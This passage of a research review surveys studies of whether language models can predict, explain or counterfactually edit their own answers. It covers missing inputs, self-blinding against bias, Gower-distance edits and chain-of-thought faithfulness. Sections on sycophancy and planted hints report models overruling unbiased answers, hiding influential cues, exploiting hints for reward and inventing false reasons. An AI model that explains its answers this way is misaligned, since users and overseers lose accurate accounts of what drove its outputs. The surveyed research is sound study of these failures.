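The last column, which covers the eight open models, gives the share of answers that differed between the short prompt and the longer one that also asked for a self-report, with the same single input in both. On every task, switching to the longer prompt changed at least half as many answers as supplying the missing input did. This makes the result harder to interpret, because answers that shift this easily might shift whenever the input changes. The study can't separate that general sensitivity from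 the effect of what the restored input contains, a limitation stated in the paper. Much of the 70% for films probably comes from unstable genre lists, since adding or dropping one genre counts as a change.

The gap between actual and predicted change remained after two corrections, though. With the short prompt on both sides, the open models still changed 60.6% of their genre lists, compared with a predicted 8.8%. When the study counted two lists as the same if they shared at least half of their combined genres, actual change fell to 22.1% and predicted change to 0.4%.

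The experimenters tried four other wordings on Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B to see how much the prompt's hint about repeating the current answer mattered. Removing the hint raised the median predicted change on films from 10.3% to 32.0%, and telling the models that a new list and a repeated one were equally expected raised it to 17.6%. Actual change for these two models was 68.8%. Across all four tasks, the new wordings gave 64 comparisons of predicted and actual change. Actual change was higher in 52, equal in 8, and lower in 4, where the gap was at most 6.9 percentage points. On networks, neither model predicted any change under any wording.

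So the hint accounts for a good part of the underprediction on films and none of it on networks.

The models also had to choose between two statements, one saying that the input they had was enough to settle the answer and one saying that the missing input would change it. This choice avoids the problem of the best single guess, but the models still chose "would change" for only 11.6% of films, and they were right 77.6% of the time when they did. The study calls these warnings precise but too rare. "Precise" seems generous for films, because random warnings would be right about 70% of the time. The warnings were much more informative on driving questions, where their median precision was 100%. However, a model could often work out that it was missing something important, because the prompt listed the missing cameras and the decisive view faced forward in 48 of the 52 questions that had one.

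Extended reasoning did not remove the gap in the two small Gemma models, the only ones for which the study could make a fair comparison. It helped when they had only the poster. The smaller model then predicted 57% of the time, instead of 6%, that the plot would change its answer, and it was still right about 95% of the time. The study did not test the two commercial models with reasoning, so they may be able to do better than they did in its tests.

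### Predicting a blind answer and acting as if blind

Someone could ask a manager who has seen a job applicant's photograph what they would have decided without it, or tell the manager to decide as if they had never seen it. The manager could correctly predict what they would have decided without the photograph and still let it sway their actual decision. They could also reach the decision they would have made without the photograph, perhaps by deliberately correcting for a bias they suspect in themselves, without being able to say beforehand what that decision would be.

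In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave both kinds of instruction to GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship. Each decision had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, which made 520 prompts. Another version of each decision left out race and gender and referred to the person as "they".

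They compared each reply with the model's blind reply, which is its reply to the version without those details. They measured each reply as the model's score for "yes" as the next word minus its score for "no", in logits. An increase of one logit multiplies the odds of "yes" over "no" by about 2.7. The table shows the average distance from the blind reply, so lower is better.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
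|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Consider only a redacted copy, placed in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know | 5.46 | 9.24 |

Every instruction moved the replies further from the blind ones, and the request for a prediction moved them furthest. To end up that far from the blind replies, the models' answers must have shifted by at least 4.1 logits on average for Qwen and 5.4 for GPT-4.1, so the models were not simply repeating their usual answers. The answers mostly moved in the wrong direction or much too far. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 normally favoured men by 0.67 logits, but when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

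Even so, the instructions made the models treat groups somewhat more equally. With the redacted copy in the conversation, race and gender no longer had a significant effect on average. A model can treat groups more equally by saying "yes" more readily to everyone, which moves its decisions further from those it would have made blind.

A "yes" that becomes much more certain adds to the average distance in logits, so the average doesn't show how many decisions were reversed. The version without race and gender came with the ordinary question, so part of the distance could also come from the phrase "if you didn't know" rather than from a failure to set those details aside. Adding the phrase to that version would show how much.

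Their other experiment used 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about washing up. Each prompt gave both sides and labelled one as the user's. Swapping the labels without changing the stories shifted Qwen's support by 16.1 logits toward the user's side and GPT-4.1's by 9.3. Here the models had to act as if they were blind to the labels, following instructions such as to answer "as if you didn't know which party was me". Qwen still favoured the user by more than 11 logits under every instruction. GPT-4.1 improved under most of them, but when told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party by 5.9 logits.

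These are old models by the standards of late 2026, and they had to reply in a single word. Newer models have similar trouble acting as if they lacked knowledge from their training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, had GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 models play survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure products and organisations. Editing the prompt can't remove this knowledge from a model, so they compared the real items with invented ones that had similar names. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a real supplement, with the made-up "Psyllyer humb". Two of the models each answered 96 questions about whether they knew a real item, and never said they did. But across five models, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented twins on a seven-point scale, so the models' own knowledge still affected their ratings.

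In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a larger effect in forecasting. They told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023 and asked about later events. The models forecast events that happened before their training data ended much better than events that happened after. The instruction closed only 48% of this gap. The remaining gap was larger for models trained for reasoning than for the others, even though 98.8% of their written reasoning did not refer to later events.

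### Calling a fresh copy

With the right tool, a model can get its blind answer instead of imagining it. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a new copy of the same model, which has no access to the conversation. The model runs the removal test itself by writing a version of the question without the biasing details, sending it to the copy and reading the reply before it answers the user.

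When using the tool was optional, the models called it only some of the time. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen called it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. Their redactions were also imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but under that instruction it left gendered pronouns in a third of its calls, and Qwen left them in 78%. Sometimes a model omitted the question. In the disputes, Qwen almost never called the tool, and the models' calls often lacked necessary information.

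To find out what the models would do with a proper blind answer, the experimenters wrote the redacted prompts themselves and inserted the copy's reply. The chance of a final "yes" then depends on how often the copy says "yes" and how often the model follows it:

P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes after seeing yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes after seeing no)

Suppose the blind copy says "yes" 70% of the time, and the model answers "yes" 95% of the time after seeing a "yes" and 10% of the time after seeing a "no". The model then answers "yes" 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 69.5%, of the time, almost the same as the copy's rate.

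Both models mostly followed the copy. In the loan and scholarship decisions, this brought their answers closer to the blind replies than they had been with no instruction, and the models no longer significantly favoured any group. In the disputes, it reduced the bias toward the user but did not eliminate it. GPT-4.1 followed the copy 83% of the time when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it did not, while Qwen followed it 94% and 89% of the time.

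Christian and Mazor conclude that the models are sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they overrule an unbiased answer they have just read. The copy's recorded answer makes the overruling easy to spot, but it is less clear whether the overruling is deliberate. The label that biased the model's first judgement is still in the conversation when the model weighs the copy's reply, so it could bias the second judgement too.

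The tool also doesn't determine what to leave out. In the study, the instructions named race, gender or the user's identity, but in ordinary use a model would have to identify a piece of evidence as a possible influence before testing its effect. The redacted prompt may still reveal the detail, for instance if a CV lists a women's college. Extra calls take time and cost money. The study also acknowledges that some decisions are fairer when the person making them knows the relevant facts than when they decide blind.

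A method that takes less compute keeps everything in one conversation. *SWAY* (2026) prompted models to consider a version of the question that presupposes a claim is true and another that presupposes it is false before answering. This reduced sycophancy more consistently than telling them not to be sycophantic. But a model that always gave the same answer would also score well on the sycophancy measure, so a good score doesn't show that the model has found the answer it would have given without the presupposition.

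### Why models expect too little change

One natural explanation is anchoring, in which a model sticks to the answer it has already written. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, showed it advice that supposedly came from another model, and then asked for a final choice. The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden behind "xx", and 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer.

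Simple copying doesn't fully account for this. In one version, the model had to say which of two numbers was even. The experimenters replaced its answer with a wrong one, and the model corrected it 74.5% of the time. But the task was very easy, and a model may copy more when it is unsure.

Anchoring could well contribute to the low predictions in the missing-input study, where the models always wrote their answer before predicting another one. But the study has no condition with the answer hidden, so it can't show how much. Anchoring can't explain the failures in Christian and Mazor's experiments, because those models had not yet answered when they received the instruction. Their replies also moved a long way, and anchoring would have kept them from moving much.

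The results on functions and networks fit a different explanation, that the models judge whether the correct answer would change rather than whether their own would. A drawing of a network contains the same numbers as the table, so a perfect reader would get the same answer from either. "No change" is therefore right about the problem but wrong about the models, which were typically about 32 percentage points more accurate with the table alone than with the drawing alone.

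This would also explain why the models expected too much change on the driving questions. When they named one set of cameras as the one that would reproduce their answer, they chose the set containing the decisive view 97% of the time. But they often gave the same answer from the other set, perhaps because the options made it easy to guess. They were therefore better at locating the evidence than at judging whether they needed it. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports the same habit in a model explicitly told to predict its own behaviour. The model mostly reasoned about the subject, for instance that a house with twice the area would probably cost much more.

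A cleaner test would compare predictions made with the model's answer visible, hidden, and replaced by a different answer. If anchoring is the cause, the models should predict more change when the answer is hidden. If the models are judging the problem, hiding the answer should make little difference, and their predictions should be wrong mainly where the models are less capable than a perfect reader.

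## Asking the model to write the edit that would flip its answer

In the methods described so far, the experimenter chooses what to change in the input and the model predicts the effect. Some researchers instead give the model a target answer and ask it to edit the input so that it would give that answer. The edited input is called a self-generated counterfactual.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, give an example with a CV. Llama 2 70B said that a candidate with a biology degree was not a good fit for a senior software job. The researchers told the model to change at most five words of the CV so that it would judge the candidate a good fit, and it replaced the degree with one in computer science. In a new conversation, the model read the edited CV and said the candidate was a good fit.

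1. Run the model on the input x and record its answer, y.
2. Ask it to edit x so that it would give a different answer, y\*, and record the edited input, x\*.
3. Run the model on x\* in a new conversation and record its answer.

The edit is valid if the model answers y\* in step 3. It is minimal if no smaller edit would have produced y\*. Some studies count any flip as valid, which is equivalent when there are only two possible answers.

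A medical example adapted from *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* shows why both properties matter. Suppose a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease, and would switch to low risk at 110 or below. A clinician who doesn't know this threshold asks what reading would have changed the prediction. A reply of 110 would be both valid and minimal. If the model replies 80, the edit is valid, but the clinician learns only that the threshold is between 80 and 135. If it replies 125, the edit is smaller but invalid, because the model would still predict high risk. A clinician who prescribed a drug to lower the patient's pressure to 125 would be surprised to get the same prediction again.

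### How often the edits work

Madsen and colleagues tried this with Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models on four data sets. The edits Llama 2 and Mistral wrote consistently flipped their answers only on film reviews, and Falcon did badly on all four. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and concluded, more hopefully, that asking for counterfactuals can produce faithful explanations that are easy to check.

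A larger study, *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025), tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six data sets and found mixed results. The table gives the percentage of edits that produced the requested answer. For the last column, the study reran the model in the original conversation, which still contained its first answer and the request for an edit.

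| Data set | Lowest model | Median model | Highest model | Median in the old conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about a person, such as a loan | 33% | 84% | 90% | 67% |
| Whether someone earns over $50,000 | 0% | 53% | 100% | 99% |
| Sentiment of financial tweets | 65% | 82% | 88% | 94% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 42% | 94% | 99% | 86% |
| Grade-school maths | 0% | 4% | 13% | 54% |
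| Whether one sentence follows from another | 23% | 72% | 91% | 86% |

The 0% for income comes from Gemma 2 9B, which almost never wrote a usable edit for that task. The next lowest model scored 6%.

The very low maths scores reflect arithmetic ability as much as self-knowledge, because the task was much harder than flipping an answer. The model had to rewrite the problem so that its answer would be a particular number, between 1 and 10 higher than before, and then solve the new problem without writing out any steps. In one example, a Llama model correctly answered 16 and then had to revise the problem so that it would answer 25. It changed a weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and in the new conversation it answered 26. The edit flipped the answer but missed the target, and the model also got its own problem wrong.

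Rerunning the edit in the old conversation raised the result for Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model on maths from 0% to 86%. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues take this as a sign that irrelevant information affects the models' mathematical reasoning. A simpler explanation may be that the old conversation contains the requested number, so the model can repeat it without solving anything.

But copying can't explain all the results. The old conversation raised validity in 25 of the 42 combinations of model and data set and lowered it in 13. On film reviews, validity for DeepSeek's reasoning model fell from 92% to 54%, possibly because the model stuck to its first answer.

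### Finding the smallest edit

Validity takes one rerun to check. Minimality is much harder, because nobody can try every possible rewrite of a film review. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* gets around this by using inputs so simple that the researchers could run the model on all of them:

- **Income:** does a person of a given age and education earn over $50,000? (1,920 combinations)
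- **House prices:** does a house with a given floor area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors cost over $1.5 million? (1,600 combinations)
- **Heart disease:** does a patient of a given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol have heart disease? (1,936 combinations)

These runs gave the model's answer to every input. For any input, the researchers could then look up whether the model's edit was valid and which input with the opposite answer was nearest.

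To measure how far apart two inputs are, they used Gower's distance. For inputs z and z′ with p features, it is

d(z, z′) = (1/p) × Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ

The distance between two inputs is the average of their differences on each feature, with each difference divided by that feature's full range. A distance of 0 means the inputs are identical, and 1 means they are at opposite extremes on every feature.

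Suppose a model prices a house with 3,000 square feet, two bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor below $1.5 million. The nearest house it prices above $1.5 million has 5,000 square feet and is otherwise the same. Floor areas in the data run from 500 to 10,000, so the distance is (2,000 / 9,500) / 4, or 0.05. If the model instead proposes the largest house in the data, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, the distance is 0.79. The edit is valid, but it overshoots by 0.74. The study calls this overshoot the excess distance and averages it over valid edits only.

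The researchers tested seven models, including o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 3.7 from Anthropic. In one version, they simply asked for an edit that would change the answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such edit, explained Gower's distance and told the model to land just across its own decision boundary. These are averages over the seven models:

| | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
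|---|---|---|---|
| Any edit: valid | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Any edit: excess distance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Smallest edit: valid | 36% | 20% | 27% |
| Smallest edit: excess distance | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Smallest edit: exactly minimal | 18% | 12% | 14% |

When the models could make any edit, they nearly always flipped their answer but changed much more than they needed to. When o3 had to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the data 46% of the time. When the models had to make the smallest edit that would flip their answer, they usually changed too little and the answer stayed the same.

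The valid edits in the second version were very good, and at least half were exactly minimal. But a model could achieve this without knowing where its threshold is. If it always changed one feature slightly, it would succeed only when the input was already next to the threshold. The researchers think this is roughly what happened. They didn't compare the models with such a fixed rule, which would have shown whether the models did any better.

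### Why the smallest edits fail

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. The trade-off remained across 20 rewordings of each request, with a more random choice of words, and under three other measures of distance. Unstable answers weren't the cause either. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its invalid edits remained invalid under every wording.

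Poor arithmetic alone doesn't explain why the models failed to write valid minimal edits. The researchers gave each model a house and asked which of four others was closest to it by Gower's distance. The three reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time, compared with 58% to 72% for the other models, but they still failed at the edits.

What the models didn't do was try to predict their own answers. The researchers read 30 of the written reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, and in none of them did it explicitly ask itself what it would say about the edited house. They then gave it a six-step procedure:

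1. Propose an edit.
2. Imagine seeing the edited input in a new conversation and predict the answer.
3. Check whether that prediction differs from the original answer.
4. Move the edit closer to the original if it does, and further away if it doesn't.
5. Repeat this for at least five edits.
6. Choose the closest edit that seemed to work.

With this approach, validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance rose too, from 0.025 to 0.033. The approach should work well for a model that can predict its own answers. The data has only 20 floor areas, so if a larger area always makes the model more likely to say "above", the model can find the threshold with five correct predictions by repeatedly halving the range.

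The model followed the steps, but its predictions were often wrong. In one trace, it had to bring the price of a 10,000-square-foot house below $1.5 million. It cut the area to 9,500 square feet, wrote that this might be enough because area matters a lot, and concluded that "based on my internal model" the price would now be lower. The failure looks like the one on yes-or-no questions, since a model that can't predict whether a given edit would change its answer has no good way to search for one that would. The researchers tried the procedure on only one model and one data set, so it could work better on others.

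### What improves with size

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, came to a more optimistic conclusion. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. They asked for minimal edits and measured how often the model's answer flipped, averaged over three kinds of prompt:

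| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama, 1B to 70B | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen, 1.5B to 72B | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama, 1B to 70B | 20% | 89% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen, 1.5B to 72B | 51% | 94% |

On average, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The gains seem to level off among the largest models. With the plain prompt, going from Qwen 32B to 72B raised the flip rate on reviews from 92% to 94% and lowered it on sentence pairs from 95% to 94%.

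Kalyvas and colleagues also report that the edits stayed close to the original text, which they describe as support for the edits being minimal. They measure closeness as roughly the share of the text that the model left unchanged, and they acknowledge that a smaller edit might still have worked. A model can also score well when its edits fail to flip its answer. With one of the prompts, the smallest Llama model scored 0.83 out of 1 for closeness on film reviews but flipped its answer only 3.5% of the time. Closeness was only weakly related to model size, with a rank correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.87 for the flip rate.

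Larger scale helps with validity. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from the same family 18 times, and the larger one produced valid edits more often in 12 comparisons and less often in 5. This contradicts their statement that smaller models tend to produce valid edits more often.

The evidence that scale helps a model find its own threshold is much weaker. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance. On average over the three data sets, o3 found an exactly minimal edit most often, 23% of the time. But Gemma 2 27B, one of the smallest models tested, came second with 19%, ahead of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Seven models from different families are too few to rule out an effect of size. The newest dates from April 2025, so current models may well do better.

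### Edits that look more human

Kalyvas and colleagues also tested a prompt that first asks the model which words caused its answer and then tells it to change only those words. They compared the edits with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence. On film reviews, 60% of Qwen 32B's changes fell inside those passages, up from 43% with the plain prompt, but its flip rate dropped from 92% to 82%. They conclude that such prompts can make explanations look more convincing while making them less faithful.

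This is true of the larger Qwen models, but not of every model tested. Compared with the plain prompt, asking for the words first raised the flip rate in 11 of 20 settings and lowered it in the other 9, which included all six settings for Qwen models with 14 billion parameters or more. It did worse against a third prompt, in which the model could see its original answer while writing the edit.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues provide stronger support for the same conclusion. They used a similar two-step prompt, and validity fell in 30 of 42 combinations of model and data set. One possible reason is that the model lists the words a person would pick and then has to work with those words, even if its answer depends on something else.

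### Flipping another model's answer

The main weakness of this test is that a model may be able to pass it without knowing anything about itself. Anyone who reads English can turn a negative review into a positive one by replacing "dull" with "engaging", and almost any competent model will then classify it as positive. Madsen and colleagues noticed this problem early on. If a model imitates human judgement well enough both when it classifies a text and when it edits one, its edits will flip its answers even if it has no self-knowledge.

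A prompt can leave it unclear whether the edit should change the model's own answer. For film reviews, Kalyvas and colleagues used a plain prompt to ask for an edit that would change what "the classifier" predicts, without telling the model that it is the classifier. For sentence pairs, they asked for a paragraph from which the statement no longer follows, which is a question about the text.

Having a model write edits for a different model tests how well it can do with general knowledge alone. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) compared methods for doing this with BERT, a much older and smaller language model, as the target. With a simple request and a single attempt, Llama 3.3 70B flipped BERT's verdict on 92% of film reviews. In the study by Kalyvas and colleagues, a similar Llama model flipped its own verdict on 82% to 96% of reviews, depending on the prompt. The comparison is rough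 because the reviews and prompts were different, but Llama did about as well on BERT without any inside knowledge of it. When the task was to classify news articles by topic, the same method flipped BERT's answer only 42% of the time, so general knowledge isn't always enough.

*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct comparison because several models classified the same edits. Five Qwen and Llama models edited news articles, film reviews and sentence pairs. With one of the two editing methods, the model that wrote the edit gave the edited text a new label 73% of the time on average, and Phi-4, an unrelated model from Microsoft, did so 75% of the time. The edits were meant as training data, so a "new" label is one that differs from the correct label of the original text, which isn't always the label the model had given it. Still, if the edits drew on something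 only the model that wrote them had access to, they should have worked better on that model than on Phi-4.

Common sense is enough to predict that a bigger house costs more, but not exactly where a particular model's estimates cross $1.5 million. This makes house prices a better test of self-knowledge.

Another option is to limit the size of the edit. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) allowed the model to change only one word, which rules out a complete rewrite. Before special training, two Tulu 2 models flipped their own answers with 5% to 30% of these edits, depending on the model and task.

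Those rates make the models look worse than they are, because changing one word often can't flip the answer. Using Twitter posts, Doi and colleagues identified the word that most influenced each model's answer and had the model replace it with a word that favoured a different answer. Even these edits flipped the answer only 33% of the time for the smaller model and 44% for the larger one, compared with 19% and 34% for the edits the models wrote unaided. A fair score would count only the inputs for which some one-word edit can flip the answer.

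### What an edit adds to a yes or a no

When the model writes the edit, the edit can reveal a factor the experimenter hadn't thought to ask about. If a model rejects a CV and then flips its decision by changing only the candidate's name, the employer learns that the decision depended on the name, whether or not the model can correctly explain why the edit works. The edit also gives a specific value, such as a blood pressure of 110, that a clinician can test.

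This test is also harder to do well on by giving the same reply every time. A model could always propose the largest house, much as it could always answer "yes" to a yes/no question, but its excess distance would be high.

An edit can also change several things at once, which helps when each of several pieces of evidence would be enough on its own to produce the answer. In the earlier example of two documents that both date a bridge to 1932, a valid edit would have to change both dates. This would show the user that the answer came from the documents.

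A model can miss one of the reasons for a decision even when the prompt includes the fixed rules that determined it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had models explain such decisions. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to disqualify them. Gemma 4 12B mentioned only the assets. If the family had reduced their assets and applied again, they would still have been rejected because of the home.

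The strongest models did much better. In at least 92% of cases where a refusal had several reasons, they named a set of facts that could reverse it if changed. This is a looser standard than writing the edit, and the models could read the rules involved, whereas a model asked about its own answer has no such list of rules.

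## Free explanations and what an observer can predict from them

Users typically ask a chatbot "Why did you answer that?" or read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Few ask whether the answer would change without a piece of evidence. The model selects which causes to mention in these free explanations, so a single rerun can't show whether an explanation is right. Some researchers plant a cue, use a removal test to find the cases where the cue changed the answer, and check whether the explanation names it. Others give the explanation to an observer and measure whether it helps the observer predict the model's answers to edited inputs.

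### Whether the model names the cue

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) began this line of work with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They took difficult reasoning questions from BIG-Bench Hard and added something to the prompt that favoured one answer, such as a supposed expert's opinion or worked examples whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. According to *Lie to Me*, these additions systematically changed the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step reasoning did not mention them.

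In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before answering. They planted six kinds of hint in questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning tended to be longer when it left out the hint. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

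Non-reasoning models named the cue less often than reasoning models. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared models in seven set-ups. Depending on the set-up, DeepSeek-R1 named the cue in 0% to 59% of the cases where it had switched its answer, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, never exceeded 7%.

Newer reasoning models name the cue more often. *Lie to Me* tested 12 open models, several of them from late 2025 or early 2026, with the same six kinds of hint and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models were least likely to mention a supposed earlier answer of their own (35.5%) and a user's suggestion (53.9%). But DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, up from 39% the year before, so some of the apparent progress probably comes from how each study words its hints and judges the replies. Three ways of judging the same 10,276 replies produced overall rates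 up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Lie to Me* used a keyword search and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. The study takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler reading is that short final answers leave out most of the reasoning. Also, a keyword match shows only that the reasoning or answer mentioned the hint. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

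These rates also leave out the cases where the hint had no effect. A model that mentioned every hint it read would score 100%, but a reader couldn't tell from its explanations which hints had affected its answers. A model may also mention a hint for another reason, such as to object to it. *Lie to Me* cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

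Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the test is running out of cases to score, because the most capable models now tend to ignore planted cues. In a summary of the paper, they report that Claude Opus 4 had begun to reliably ignore such cues and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The problem is less acute for open models; in *Lie to Me*, the hint changed the answer in roughly 29% of hinted runs.

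*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a different objection, that written reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. In the metals example, the professor's sentence might lead the model to look for arguments for rhenium, and one of those arguments might determine the answer. Written reasoning that gave only that argument would be incomplete, but the argument would still have influenced the answer.

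Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested directly whether written reasoning affects the answer. They asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in over 99% of the answers. They then inserted a sentence into the model's own reasoning saying that it should avoid Einstein, with either a plausible reason (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name) or an extreme one ("I HATE HUMAN"). Afterwards they asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein in your list?" These are the averages over 50 such lists:

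| Model | Inserted reason | Left the item out | Gave the inserted reason when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 56% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 74% | 5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 93% | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 92% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 86% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 92% | 1% |

The inserted sentence clearly changed the answers, but the models often made up other reasons for them, such as wanting a more diverse range of fields. The extreme reason and the plausible one both had a large effect, yet the models were far less likely to repeat the extreme one. Their explanations therefore depended on how the reason sounded as well as on its effect.

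Some of the figures in the last column may be too low. One passage of the paper describes asking the follow-up only when the model had left the item out, and another describes asking it after all 30,000 runs. If the second is right, DeepSeek-R1's 35% is a share of all its runs, including many in which it had listed the item, and the rate among runs that left the item out could be as high as 63%.

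### Opposite reports about the same answers

Karvonen and colleagues used both kinds of question on the same cases. Besides asking the two Qwen models whether removing the cue would change their answer, Karvonen and colleagues asked them why they had given it. A judge model then decided whether each explanation credited the cue. They also showed Claude Opus 4.8 the same conversations and asked why the model had answered as it did. The table shows how often each explanation credited the cue:

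| Who explained the answer | Moral disputes, cue had an effect | Moral disputes, no effect | MMLU, cue had an effect | MMLU, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 90% | 43% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

On the MMLU questions where the cue had an effect, Qwen3-8B mentioned the cue in 9% of its explanations, but had answered "yes" 99% of the time when asked directly whether its answer would differ without the cue. So in at least 90% of these cases, it answered "yes" but left the cue out of its explanation.

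The model's replies seem more likely to follow from the form of the question than from a tendency to hide or confess what influenced it. Reading only the explanations could suggest that it hides these influences, and reading only the yes-or-no replies that it readily confesses them. But if the model knew which cues had mattered and left them out of its explanations, it should have said "yes" more often when the cue mattered, and it didn't. "Why did you answer B?" can be a request for reasons to think B is correct, and a model that gives those reasons has answered the question without denying that the cue played a part. A direct claim about the cue invites the model to agree or disagree, and Qwen3-8B agrees.

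On MMLU, the larger model showed the opposite pattern. When the cue had an effect, the model's free explanation named it as a reason 38% of the time, but the model correctly answered that removing the cue would matter only 19% of the time. So in at least 19% of these cases, it named the cue as a reason but wrongly answered that its answer would be the same without it. The free explanations predicted the cue's effect better than the direct question did, with a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 compared with 0.59.

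The form of the question also affects outside observers. Opus was asked to judge whether removing the user's opinion would change Qwen3-8B's moral verdicts, and it said yes in 67% of the cases where the verdict did change and 12% of the cases where it did not. When asked to explain the same verdicts, it said the user's opinion had influenced every one. Those explanations would get a perfect score on a test that counts only the cases where the opinion mattered.

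### Measuring what an explanation adds

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed a broader test, counterfactual simulatability, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. An explanation passes if it lets an observer predict how the model will answer related questions. The test doesn't require researchers to plant a cue or decide in advance what a good explanation should mention. A confident but wrong explanation can lower the score.

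For example, GPT-5.2 predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job, and gave her very short time at the company as the strongest reason. The edited version of the question described a woman with a postgraduate degree who had worked at the company for three to five years. An observer who believed the explanation would expect the prediction to change, and it did.

The observer is usually another language model. To find out what the explanation contributes, researchers have it predict each answer twice:

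1. Run the model on the input x and record its answer and explanation.
2. Show the observer x, the answer and an edited input x′, and ask how the model will answer x′.
3. Ask again, this time with the explanation included.
4. Run the model on x′ and score both predictions.

The difference between the two accuracies is the simulatability gain. But an observer that is already right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

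Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Observers predicted Qwen 3 32B's answers with 71.18% accuracy without its explanations and 81.44% with them. The normalized gain is the share of errors that the explanations removed, here 0.1026 / 0.2882, or 35.6%. A gain of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they didn't help, and a negative gain means that they made the observers less accurate.

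### The case that explanations help

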